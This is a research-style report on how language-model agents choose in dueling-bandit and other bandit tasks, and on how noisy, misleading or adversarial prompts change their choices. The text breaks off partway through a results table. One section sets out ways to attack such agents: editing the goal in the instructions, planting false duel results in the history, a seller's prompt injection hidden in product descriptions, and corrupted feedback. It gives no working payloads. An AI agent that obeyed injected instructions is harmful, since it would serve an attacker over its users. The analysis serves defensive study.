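# How robust language-model agents are to noisy and adversarial prompts when they choose by repeated comparison

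## What is a sequential preference task, and how can a prompt go wrong in one?

In a sequential preference task, a chooser looks for the best of several options by repeatedly comparing two at a time, learning from each comparison only which one won. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied such tasks for years with algorithms designed for them. More recently, they have given the tasks to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. A language model chooses based on its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, so a mistake or a lie in the prompt can affect its choice.

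Suppose a cook wants to know which of five dishes a regular guest likes best. Serving him two small plates and asking which he prefers works better than asking for marks out of ten, because he may give the same dish a seven on Monday and an eight on Thursday. A guest who likes the curry better than the stew will still pick the stew on some evenings, so the cook has to serve the same pair several times before she can believe the result. But the guest has to eat a poor dish every evening she spends testing one, so a good method keeps those evenings few.

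Yue, Broder and colleagues (2012) described this situation mathematically in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. They had in mind a company that installs a search engine with several built-in ranking methods, mixes the results of two methods into one list, and infers from users' clicks which method they preferred. The same mathematics is now used to compare language models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) treats each model as an option and each human preference between two models' answers as a comparison. In its example, which uses data from the public voting site Chatbot Arena on tasks with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beats every other model in the table.

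### Arms, duels and regret

The terms come from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In an ordinary bandit problem, a player pulls one of several arms and receives a numerical payoff. In the *dueling bandit problem*, the player picks two arms and learns which one won. An *arm* is one of the options, and a *duel* is one noisy comparison of two arms. K is the number of arms, and T, the horizon, is the total number of duels in the task.

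Yue and colleagues write the chance that arm b beats arm b′ as

P(b beats b′) = 1/2 + ε(b, b′).

The gap ε, as *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) calls it, lies between −1/2 and 1/2. It is zero when both arms are equally likely to win, and it changes sign when the arms are swapped. In this model, the win probabilities stay the same throughout the task, and one duel does not affect the next. The player does not know any of these probabilities at the start.

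The goal is to find the *Condorcet winner*, the arm that beats every other arm more than half the time, so that its gap over each of them is positive. This arm may not have the best average record. Suppose the curry beats both the stew and the soup on 51 evenings in 100, while the stew beats the soup on 95. The curry is the Condorcet winner with an average of 51 per cent, although the stew averages 72. The arm with the best average is called the Borda winner, and Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, point out that a dueling algorithm needs special methods to avoid picking it by mistake. Real-world problems may have no Condorcet winner, as *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) observes, but the experiments with language models described below all have one by construction.

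Regret measures what the search costs. Call the best arm b\*, and let a(t) and a′(t) be the two arms that the player picks in round t. *Strong regret* charges for both arms:

Strong regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of [ ε(b\*, a(t)) + ε(b\*, a′(t)) ].

*Weak regret* charges only for the better of the two:

Weak regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of min{ ε(b\*, a(t)), ε(b\*, a′(t)) }.

A guest who tastes two plates and eats only the one he likes suffers weak regret, while one who has to finish both suffers strong regret. Weak regret is zero in any round that includes the best arm, but strong regret is zero only when the best arm duels itself. Choosing the same arm twice, such as curry for both plates, is how a player indicates that it has finished searching and settled on that arm.

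The two measures also grow differently over time. Yue and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, strong regret grows at least with the logarithm of T under any algorithm. In *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) found algorithms whose weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long the task runs. This is possible because once the best arm is in every duel, the player can keep testing rivals against it without adding weak regret.

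Papers calculate regret differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. *Batched Dueling Bandits* counts half of each round's strong regret. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) ignores the gaps and assigns each round a regret of either one or zero. The figures below use the two formulas above.

### Five arms with known strengths

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, built several test cases to see how language models handle the dueling bandit problem. The one they use most, "Transitive-Easy", has five arms with hidden utilities of 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An arm's chance of winning a duel is its own utility divided by the sum of both arms' utilities. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a long-standing model of paired comparisons. Xia and colleagues shuffled the arms so that a habit of picking the first one listed wouldn't help, and the best arm became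 number 5.

| Rival | Its utility | Chance that arm 5 beats it | Gap of arm 5 over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 | 0.4 | 71.4% | 0.214 |
| Arm 2 | 0.3 | 76.9% | 0.269 |
| Arm 1 | 0.2 | 83.3% | 0.333 |
| Arm 4 | 0.1 | 90.9% | 0.409 |

A duel between arms 5 and 3 adds 0.214 to the strong regret and nothing to the weak regret. A duel between arms 3 and 2 leaves out the best arm, so it adds 0.214 + 0.269 = 0.484 to the strong regret and 0.214, the smaller of the two gaps, to the weak regret. A duel between arms 1 and 4 adds 0.742 to the strong regret and 0.333 to the weak regret. A duel between arm 5 and itself adds nothing to either.

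These small per-round regrets add up over the experiments' 2,000 rounds. A player who drew two different arms at random in every round would collect a strong regret of about 981 and a weak regret of about 303. A player who found arm 5 immediately but kept pairing it with arm 3 would finish with a perfect weak regret of zero but a mediocre strong regret of about 429.

### Exploring, exploiting, and when to stop

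In every bandit problem, the player has to balance exploring, which means trying arms whose quality is uncertain, against exploiting, which means using the arm that looks best so far. A player who stops exploring too early risks settling on the wrong arm for the rest of the task, while one who never stops wastes turns gathering information that has no further use.

How quickly one can stop depends on how orderly the preferences are. In Transitive-Easy the arms form a ranking: arm 5 beats arm 3, arm 3 beats arm 2, and so on. The gaps between arms also follow this ranking, in two ways that Yue and colleagues state as formal assumptions. Under *strong stochastic transitivity*, if i ranks above j and j above k, the gap between i and k is at least as large as the gap between i and j and the gap between j and k. The *stochastic triangle inequality* adds that it is no larger than their sum. When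 preferences have this structure, a duel between two arms also gives information about a third.

Preferences can also run in a circle. Xia and colleagues built cases in which arm 1 usually beats arm 2, arm 2 beats arm 3, arm 3 beats arm 4, and arm 4 beats arm 1, while arm 5 beats all four. Arm 5 is still the best, but the other four can't be ranked. Irregular preferences also occur outside constructed cases. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) measured preferences among six search-ranking methods, and its analysis allows for violations of strong transitivity. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) sorts algorithms by what they assume. Many of the later ones assume only that there is a Condorcet winner, an arm that, like arm 5, usually beats each of the others.

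Yue and colleagues' method, *Interleaved Filter 2* (IF2), needs the full ladder of assumptions. It is an explore-then-exploit algorithm that eliminates arms until one is left, then plays that arm against itself until the task ends.

IF2 begins by drawing one arm at random as the incumbent. The incumbent duels each remaining arm once, then each of them once more, in rotation, and IF2 keeps a count for every pairing. After t duels of a pairing it has an observed share of wins and draws an interval around that share, reaching to either side by

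c(t) = √( ln(1/δ) / t ).

δ is the risk of error allowed in a single match. IF2 sets it to 1/(TK²), which is 1/50,000 with 2,000 rounds and five arms. A match ends when the whole interval lies on one side of one half, and IF2 then permanently eliminates the loser. If the loser is the incumbent, the rival takes its place and the counts restart from zero. IF2 then also removes every arm that was trailing the old incumbent, even by a margin too small to decide a match. Yue and colleagues call this step pruning. The ladder justifies it, because an arm that trailed the old incumbent is very unlikely to be better than the arm that beat that incumbent.

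The width of the interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed average is likely to be from its true value. At any given moment, the true value falls outside the interval with probability at most 2δ², which is far below δ. This margin allows IF2 to check the count after every duel, even though each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Over the whole task, IF2 eliminates the best arm with probability at most 1/T, which is 1 in 2,000 here.

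At this level of caution, narrowing the interval enough to confirm a gap ε takes about ln(50,000)/ε² duels, or 10.82/ε². Separating arm 5 from arm 3, a gap of 0.214, takes about 236 duels. Separating the other arms from arm 3 takes about 150 duels for arm 2, 98 for arm 1 and 65 for arm 4. Even if one arm wins every duel, the interval can't confirm that it is better before the 44th.

Suppose that IF2 starts with arm 2 as the incumbent and that every observed share equals its true value. After 150 rotations, or 600 duels, arm 5 has conclusively beaten arm 2. IF2 prunes arms 1 and 4 because they are trailing arm 2, but keeps arm 3, which is ahead of it. Arm 5 then needs 236 more duels to eliminate arm 3, and from round 837 onwards it duels itself and adds no regret. The search incurs a strong regret of about 356 and a weak regret of about 113, roughly a third of what random play would have incurred.

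The rotation keeps IF2 from getting stuck comparing two poor arms. In a plain knockout tournament, arm 3 might meet arm 2 in an early match. The gap between them is only 0.071, so telling them apart would take about 2,120 duels, more than the entire task. IF2 runs all of the incumbent's matches side by side, so the best arm soon beats the incumbent and ends such a match. A match with the best arm needs a number of duels proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the gap between the two best arms. Each duel adds only about ε of regret, so the match's total regret is proportional to 1/ε. From this, Yue and colleagues derive an expected regret of order (K/ε) log T for IF2, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

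These guarantees weaken when the preferences are close or circular. In the harder of the two circular cases, arm 5 beats each rival only 60 per cent of the time. A single match then takes about 1,080 duels, so four matches do not fit into 2,000 rounds. Pruning also becomes less safe. If arm 2 is the incumbent in this case, arm 1 can defeat it after about 120 rotations. When that happens, there is about a one per cent chance that arm 5 is trailing arm 2 through bad luck and is pruned along with the losing arms. That risk is still small, but it is about twenty times the risk that IF2 guarantees on a ladder.

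### A language model as the player

Xia and colleagues use a language model with no training for the task as a *standalone agent*, which picks every pair of arms itself based on the text of its prompt. The prompt has three parts.

The prompt opens by describing the task. In this description, the model is a dueling bandit algorithm with five arms, one of which beats each of the others more than half the time, and it must choose two arms in each round. Its reward is the sum of the two arms' chances of beating the best arm, and its goal is to maximise its total reward. Since an arm's chance of beating the best arm is one half minus its gap, the reward in a round equals one minus that round's strong regret. Maximising total reward therefore minimises total strong regret. The prompt also states that the best arm earns the most by dueling itself.

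The second part is a summary of the history. For each pair of arms, ordinary software outside the model records how many duels each arm has won and what share of the pair's duels that is. Before the first duel, every pair has zero wins on both sides and a share of 0.5. The third part is an instruction to think step by step, then give a short analysis and a pair of arms. The software runs the duel, updates the summary and sends the prompt again.

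The model is thus given much the same counts that IF2 keeps, but it has no rule for when a count is large enough. The formula for IF2's interval prevents it from dismissing an arm after ten straight defeats. A language model has no such restriction in its prompt, and whether it dismisses the arm depends on how it happens to read the text. A *hybrid agent* uses a classical algorithm to test the model's suggestions before a decision is made; Xia and colleagues built one called LEAD.

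### Where errors and manipulation get in

The word "noise" has two meanings here. A duel is noisy because the better arm sometimes loses, which is part of the task even when everyone is honest. A *noisy prompt* contains errors or irrelevant detail that nobody aimed at a particular outcome. An *adversarial prompt* is one that someone has altered to make the agent choose badly or choose their option. Accidental errors push choices in different directions and partly cancel, so an average over many of them is a fair measure of the harm. That average doesn't measure the harm from an attacker, who looks for the one change that does the most damage and then repeats it.

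Errors and attacks can enter at four places, and an attacker at one of them has quite different powers from an attacker at another.

The instructions come first in the prompt, and they can contain simple errors. Xia and colleagues print a prompt that gives the horizon as 1,000 rounds, although their experiments ran for 2,000. (The model's output in one of their transcripts mentions 2,000, so the error may be only in the printed version.) The difference would hardly matter for IF2, because halving the horizon only shortens the match between arms 5 and 3 from 236 duels to 221. An attack on the instructions can do far more harm, since it can change the agent's goal. Xia and colleagues test one that changes "maximise" to "minimise". The agent still receives true duel results but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The attacker needs no knowledge of the arms but must be able to edit the operator's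 own text, which is a strong assumption.

The history summary is the model's only memory of earlier rounds. A software fault might drop some duels from it or swap two arms. An attacker with access to the summary can invent results, but needs to know which arm to target. The attacker doesn't control the duels, so new, real results can eventually outweigh the false ones, but only if the agent keeps dueling the targeted arm, because an agent that drops it immediately never collects those results.

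In their own test of this kind, Xia and colleagues give the best arm ten false defeats against each rival and classify this as a noisy prompt. By the definitions above it is closer to an attack, because accidental errors would not usually count against the best arm in its comparisons with all four rivals.

Their arms are named only by numbers, which leaves almost no room for noise or attacks through the third point of entry, the names and descriptions of the options. A shopping agent, by contrast, reads brand names, prices and sales copy, and a familiar brand may sway its choice even if nobody planned it. The typical attacker here is a seller. We can assume that he writes only the text of his own option, sees neither the instructions nor the history, and does not care which arm is best as long as his own wins. He has the least access of the four attackers but is probably the most common,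 because writing that text is part of his ordinary business. He may simply praise his product, or he may use *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent should treat only as data.

The feedback, meaning the reported result of each duel, can also be wrong. A guest may misspeak, or a user may click on the wrong link. *Feedback corruption* can also be deliberate, as when somebody sends automated votes to a site that compares products. Theorists usually limit the number of results this attacker can change, called his budget, because the agent could learn nothing if he could change them all. The attacker doesn't alter the instructions, and the agent sees an accurate copy of the recorded history, but some of the recorded results are false.

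Real attackers need not keep to one place. Xia and colleagues also analyse in theory an attacker who watches which pair of arms the agent picks. Whenever the pair includes the best arm, he alters the prompt so that this arm has a fixed probability of dropping out of the duel, but he can do this only a limited number of times. He has to know the best arm already, see every choice before it takes effect, and write to the prompt in the middle of the task. Few outsiders could do all that, so a result against such an attacker describes a worst case rather than what a dishonest seller would be likely to achieve.

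Most of these problems don't affect a classical algorithm such as IF2. It reads no instructions or product descriptions and keeps its own counts, so a false summary in a prompt can't mislead it, but false feedback can. Suppose arm 3 is the incumbent and an attacker reverses every win of arm 5 over arm 3 in their first 44 duels, which takes about 31 false reports. IF2 then discards arm 5, the best arm, and never compares it again.

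## How well do language models choose when the prompt is honest?

Given an accurate prompt, the strongest language model in Xia and colleagues' experiments soon included the best arm in its duels but rarely settled on it. Bad prompts exploit weaknesses an agent already has, so this behaviour is the baseline for the rest of this report.

Xia and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview. They also tested Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B but do not discuss its results. Each experiment ran for 2,000 rounds and was repeated five times for the language models and twenty times for the nine classical algorithms, including IF2. The prompt followed a format that had done best in earlier work on ordinary bandits, so the models had about as much help as a prompt could offer at the time. Because five repetitions are few and the paper reports regret as curves without a table,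 the broad patterns are more reliable than small differences.

### Finding the best arm without settling on it

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed at the task and sometimes got stuck comparing poor arms. GPT-4 Turbo did much better. It had lower weak regret than the classical algorithms on both test cases with a clear ranking, and its results on Transitive-Easy also varied less from run to run. But its strong regret kept growing, while that of the better classical algorithms levelled off.

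The two results are consistent because GPT-4 Turbo kept pairing the best arm with another strong arm, which adds strong regret in every round but no weak regret. In Transitive-Easy, a player who always paired arms 5 and 3 would finish with more strong regret than IF2 did in the worked example above, even though IF2 spent more than 800 rounds searching.

Weak regret also penalises this habit only lightly. A player that can't tell which of two arms is better can pair them in every round, and its weak regret will be zero as long as one of them is the best arm. GPT-4 Turbo did best on weak regret, which its prompt never mentioned. The goal in the prompt amounts to minimising strong regret, and the model fell short on that measure.

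One of its printed answers shows how this happens. GPT-4 Turbo notes that arm 5 has beaten every other arm more than half the time and is probably the Condorcet winner, and that arms 5 and 3 have already met many times. It then picks the same pair again because another duel might confirm the result, which is true of any further duel. It doesn't consider whether the extra evidence is worth choosing a probably weaker arm again. In another printed answer, GPT-4 Turbo does pair arm 5 with itself, but it has to reach that conclusion again in every round.

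Part of the trouble is the idea of an arm dueling itself. Xia and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview the usual description of the task, which says that the best arm earns the most by dueling itself, and then asked whether an arm can do so. All four answers they print call such a duel pointless or impossible because it would not show which arm is better. That is a good reason to avoid self-duels while exploring, but once the search is over, the agent no longer needs information and collects the full reward by dueling the best arm against itself. Xia and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few tasks of this kind in training and so relied on the ordinary meaning of "duel" instead of the instructions.

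o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, showed nearly the opposite pattern. It paired the best arm with itself much more often, which brought its strong regret below GPT-4 Turbo's. In other rounds it left the best arm out altogether, so its weak regret was worse.

o1-preview chose differently in two answers based on nearly identical records. In both records, arm 5 had won three quarters of its duels with arms 1 and 2, about 65 per cent of those with arm 3, and all of those with arm 4. In one answer, o1-preview chose arm 5 twice. In the other, it again identified arm 5 as the likely best arm, but then looked for the two arms with the highest chance of beating it and chose arms 3 and 2. It overlooked arm 5 itself, which has an even chance against itself, better than any other arm's. The history summary may have contributed to this mistake because it lists only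 pairs of different arms.

A duel between arms 3 and 2 adds more than twice as much strong regret as a duel between arms 5 and 3, the pair GPT-4 Turbo chose most often, while a duel of arm 5 against itself adds none. A player who switches between arms 3 and 2 and the self-duel will have less strong regret than one who always pairs arms 5 and 3 if the duel between arms 3 and 2 takes up less than about 44 per cent of the rounds. This is how o1-preview could make worse errors than GPT-4 Turbo and still have less strong regret.

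### Narrowing the field too early

GPT-4 Turbo dropped most of the arms very early and was soon comparing the same few over and over, but it never quite finished its search. The classical algorithms spread their duels more widely. Xia and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo overrates arms that happen to win their first comparisons.

The danger depends on the gaps between the arms. In Transitive-Easy, arm 5 beats arm 3 in 71 per cent of duels, so it trails arm 3 after five duels only about 14 per cent of the time. In Transitive-Hard, where the utilities are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, arm 5 beats arm 3 in only 56 per cent of duels and trails after five about 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's small set usually included arm 5 in both cases, which protected the model from the worst outcome. Xia and colleagues went on to show that a history beginning with false defeats for arm 5 removes that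 protection.

Continued testing can be reasonable in Transitive-Hard. The gap between the two best arms is only 0.056, so IF2 would need about 3,500 duels to separate them, and only 2,000 are available. Failing to settle on an arm is a clearer fault in Transitive-Easy, where 236 duels are enough.

The task was harder for GPT-4 Turbo with ten arms than with five. The model still beat the classical algorithms in the first rounds, but its regret grew noticeably worse later on. If Xia and colleagues used the same formula for the utilities as with five arms, the gap between the two best arms fell only from 0.214 to 0.190. The number of pairs rose from 10 to 45, so the model had to find the important lines in a much longer summary. Many of those lines stay almost empty when a player settles on a few arms early.

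Circular preferences had a similar effect on GPT-4 Turbo, which began well and then lost its advantage in weak regret. The summary is easy to misread in these cases. In the harder one, arm 5 beats every rival 60 per cent of the time, while arm 1 beats arm 2 in 80 per cent of their duels. Anyone who looks for the largest winning margin will pick arm 1, even though it loses to arms 4 and 5. Xia and colleagues ran only GPT-4 Turbo on the circular cases, so they can't show whether o1-preview's longer reasoning would have helped.

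### The same weaknesses with numeric rewards

Ordinary bandit tasks are a useful comparison because researchers have tested more models on them. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduces a collection of these tasks called BanditBench. It has 16 versions of the basic problem, with 5 or 20 arms and large or small differences between them. It also has two *contextual* tasks, in which the best arm depends on the user. In these, the agent reads a description of a user and recommends one of 10 or 30 films.

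Nie and colleagues compared the models with a classical algorithm called UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". UCB gives each arm a score,

score = average reward so far + α √( ln t / N ),

and picks the arm with the highest one. Here t is the number of rounds played, N is how often the player has picked this arm, and α sets how strongly the algorithm favours exploring. The second term is a bonus for arms with little evidence. It shrinks each time the player picks the arm, so UCB gradually moves from exploring to exploiting without needing a separate decision to stop.

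The simplest prompt listed every past choice and its reward. A second version replaced the list with each arm's average reward and number of picks. In a third, ordinary software calculated the two terms of the UCB score and put them in the prompt as *algorithmic hints*, so the model only had to add them and choose the arm with the largest total. Nie and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, training it further on records of UCB's choices.

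The table gives win rates for two Google models. A model's win rate is the percentage of its pairings with other models and methods, across all tasks, in which it earned a significantly higher total reward.

| Help given | Flash, basic tasks | Pro, basic tasks | Flash, contextual | Pro, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of past rounds | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Summary | 34.8 | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
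| Algorithmic hints | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| Best fine-tuning | 65.6 | not tested | 89.3 | not tested |
| Classical algorithm alone | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

On the basic tasks, hints were no better than a summary, probably because the summary already contains the two numbers needed to compute the UCB score. Hints made a large difference on the contextual tasks, where no such simple summary exists. Even when given both terms of the score, Gemini 1.5 Pro won far less often than UCB. A lack of information doesn't explain this gap on the basic tasks, because adding the terms and choosing the option with the largest total would have matched UCB.

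Fine-tuning helped the most, lifting Flash, the smaller model, above Pro. Some of the improvement carried over to harder problems. After training only on easy tasks with five arms, Flash won 48.4 per cent of its pairings on hard tasks with twenty, up from 34.0 per cent. But the results depended heavily on the form of the training data. On the basic tasks, Flash reached 65.6 per cent after training on full lists of rounds but only 28.3 per cent after training on records that included the hints, lower than its result with an ordinary summary and no training.

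Nie and colleagues also tracked how often each player picked the best arm in the tasks with yes-or-no rewards. UCB's share rose from 33 per cent after 100 rounds to 65 per cent after 1,000. With a summary, Flash's share rose from 9 to 11 per cent, slightly below the roughly 12.5 per cent expected from random picking on this mix of tasks, and Pro's rose from 15 to 24 per cent. Flash hardly explored. Pro sampled its least-used arm almost as much as UCB did in the first 100 rounds, but made much less use of the evidence it collected than UCB did.

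This complicates a suggestion by Xia and colleagues. They contrast GPT-4 Turbo's low weak regret with the failures on numeric rewards, and suspect that models find comparisons easier than numbers. But their summaries also consist of numbers, and ordinary bandits have no counterpart to weak regret, because the player picks only one arm per round and every poor choice adds to the regret. Strong regret is the closest match, and by that measure language models do worse than the classical algorithms in both kinds of task.

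### Greed and haste

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) investigated why three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 explore poorly. They gave the models ordinary 50-round bandits and counted how many arms each model tried at least once. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of them on average and the two larger ones 65 per cent. The models did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten rounds, then mostly repeated whichever arm had given the best rewards so far. When they didn't write out their reasoning before each choice, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms.

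The smallest model also tended to pick whichever arm appeared most often in its history, even if that arm gave low rewards. When one arm's name filled the history, the smallest model chose that arm 96 per cent of the time. The largest model mostly avoided this copying, choosing the repeated arm 14 per cent of the time, but it was still greedy.

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether the largest model follows a good method when it knows one. They asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score and then act on the result. Its calculations gave the correct arm 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo's printed answer correctly names arm 5 as the probable winner, then makes a choice that doesn't follow from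 this.

Greedy choice may also explain GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour in the dueling task. In an ordinary bandit, a greedy player keeps repeating its favourite arm. In a duel it must pick two, and if it assumes an arm cannot duel itself, it will keep picking its favourite and the runner-up. This looks like endless exploration, even though the player no longer tries the other arms. Xia and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why the model narrows its choices early and then fails to settle on one arm.

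Much of the problem goes away if software makes the first choices. When Schmied and colleagues had the agent try every arm once before choosing freely, the largest model came close to the UCB algorithm. Training with rewards for good choices also helped, but less. The smallest model tried 12 per cent more of the arms after training but still explored less than UCB.

The pattern extends beyond these small models. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates what an agent loses by not discovering good options from what it loses by not using those it has discovered. Almost all the models it tests explored no better than a random player. The exceptions were Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of Mistral Large's remaining loss came from poor use of the options it had found.

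Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, studied a more open task, the computer game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to discover new elements. Within 500 attempts, people discovered 42 on average, GPT-4o 35 and the larger of two Llama models 25, while o1 discovered 177. Pan and colleagues then examined the series of layers through which the larger Llama model processes text. Information about how rarely the model had used an element was clearest in layer 2, and about how many further discoveries an element might open up in layer 72. The model's choices were easiest to predict from layer 1, so Pan and colleagues argue that it decides before the more useful information is ready.

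That explanation rests on correlations in one model, and the game is quite different from a bandit task. o1 may also have benefited from knowing the game, since players have published its recipes online. Still, its score suggests that weak exploration is not a fixed property of language models.

### What newer models have changed

The dueling results are old for this field. Xia and colleagues published the final version of their paper in July 2025, but all the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no repetition of the experiments with newer models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, from September 2026, includes newer models, but they are the arms, and a classical algorithm chooses among them.

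The closest evidence comes from *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025), whose revised version covers three models from the GPT-5 family. Harris and Slivkins tested exploiting separately from exploring. To test exploiting, they gave each model a finished history of rewards for five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more mistakes as the history grew longer and the top two averages got closer. GPT-5-mini answered correctly every time.

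This removes one likely cause of the older failures, since a model that misreads its history can't choose well from it. But each test involves only a single choice, so it can't show whether GPT-5-mini would explore enough to produce a useful history, or whether it would pair the best arm with itself for the remaining thousand rounds.

The newer models also had more trouble when the best arm depended on context. In tasks where the rewards followed a linear rule, GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but linear regression, a standard statistical method, beat both. Harris and Slivkins then described the contexts and actions in words and made the rewards non-linear, which should have favoured a language model. Regression found the best action only 70 per cent of the time in this version, but GPT-5.2 still did worse.

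Letting a model write and run code helped on the linear task. GPT-4 with this tool did better than GPT-5.2 without it. However, the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, while GPT-4 alone cost a few dollars and took under five minutes. On the task in words, GPT-4o with the same tool did worst of all the versions tested.

Harris and Slivkins found the models more useful for exploring when there were too many options to try and the options had meaningful names. When asked for a few films to recommend or titles for a scientific abstract, the models suggested better candidates than the simpler methods did, and a standard bandit algorithm could then choose among them. Xia and colleagues' arms were only numbered, so a model had no knowledge of the options to use.

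## How much do wording, labels and order change the choices?

Two prompts can describe the same problem with the same evidence and still lead a language model to different choices, because the arms' names, their order and the story around the task can also affect what it chooses. In some experiments, changing the wording switches the model's choice from the best arm to the worst.

### Thirty-two prompts for one problem

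*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a standard five-armed bandit. The best arm gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent. The paper used two versions of each of five parts of the prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Basic version | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The agent presses buttons | The agent picks advertisements to show to users |
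| Framing | Neutral | A hint to balance exploring and exploiting |
| History | A list of every round | The number of picks and average reward for each arm |
| Answer | One arm | A probability for each arm, from which software draws one |
| Reasoning | Answer only | Step-by-step reasoning before the answer |

Five parts of the prompt each have two versions, which makes 2⁵ = 32 prompts. None of the changes gives the model new information about the arms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For GPT-4, they sometimes repeated the request for reasoning at the end of the prompt. Because GPT-4 was expensive, they tried only ten combinations on it, with ten runs of 100 rounds each. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

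Only one combination of model, temperature and prompt led to good exploration. It used GPT-4 at temperature zero, with a prompt that included the button story, the hint about exploring, the summary and the repeated request for reasoning, and that asked for a single arm.

Most of the others ended in *suffix failure*, meaning the agent never chose the best arm again after the early rounds. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of the task in five out of ten runs. A purely greedy algorithm does this 48 per cent of the time and UCB 2 per cent. Two prompts that asked for probabilities avoided suffix failure, but the agent never narrowed its choices. Even its least-used arm got 8 to 10 per cent of the rounds, compared with about 4 per cent under UCB.

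No single change explains the success. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues added only the summary to the basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in six of ten runs. It had them in seven with only the hint and in five with only the reasoning. Ten runs are too few to rank these prompts, but none was clearly better than the basic one. Making all three changes together reduced the failures to three, and also repeating the request for reasoning reduced them to zero. In a larger test, with 40 runs of 200 rounds, the winning prompt had a failure rate of 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when a list of rounds replaced the summary.

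Total reward over 100 rounds would have hidden the problem. The basic prompt had a higher median reward than the winning prompt, because in about half its runs GPT-4 happened to settle on the best arm early. The basic prompt's reward fell well behind only when Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the task to 500 rounds.

These models date from 2023, so the failure rates are out of date, but the lesson about prompts has held up better. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that another group later got both GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed on the same problem with a prompt that asked for probabilities, the answer format that had failed before. That prompt also asked for reasoning and rescaled the past results, and without the rescaling the models failed again. A change that helps in one prompt can do nothing or do harm in another, so a result from a single prompt is hard to generalise.

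### Names that help and names that mislead

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how the arms' names affect newer models. Their *semantic bandit* is an ordinary bandit in which the researchers also control the labels and the story. Its three arms pay an average of 75, 50 and 25 points, and the agent gets ten turns. The prompt, adapted from Krishnamurthy and colleagues' best one, lists each arm's name, how often the agent has picked it and its average reward so far.

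The labels came in four kinds:

- neutral codes, such as "f4tjo5"
- rank labels: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
- words with a good, neutral or bad ring, such as "phenomenal", "typical" and "repulsive"
- descriptions that call for knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert".

The best arm had the most attractive label in the helpful version and swapped labels with the worst arm in the misleading version. Austin and colleagues placed the labels in three stories: an openly described bandit problem, a farmer choosing between fields, and a web shop recommending clothes to a user in a known climate. They tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with ten runs per condition, and shuffled the arms before each run.

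They measured the outcome as normalised regret, the reward the agent lost as a share of the most it could have lost:

Normalised regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of [ r(best) − r(a(t)) ] / ( T × [ r(best) − r(worst) ] ).

Here r is an arm's average reward, a(t) is the arm picked in turn t, and T is the number of turns. An agent that always picks the best arm scores 0, one that always picks the worst scores 1, and one that picks at random scores about 0.5. UCB1, a standard version of UCB, tries every arm once, which loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points out of a possible 10 × 50 = 500. If the rewards have no noise, it then stays with the best arm and finishes at 75/500 = 0.15. An agent can score below 0.15 only by skipping a poor arm, which takes luck or a helpful label.

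The table gives normalised regret without noise. In cells with two numbers, the first is for helpful labels and the second is for misleading ones. UCB1 scores 0.15 throughout.

| Model and labels | Bandit | Farm | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, ranks | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.90 |
| Qwen3, descriptions | not tested | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
| Qwen3, good and bad words | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
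| Qwen3, codes | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| OLMo, ranks | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| OLMo, descriptions | not tested | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| OLMo, good and bad words | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
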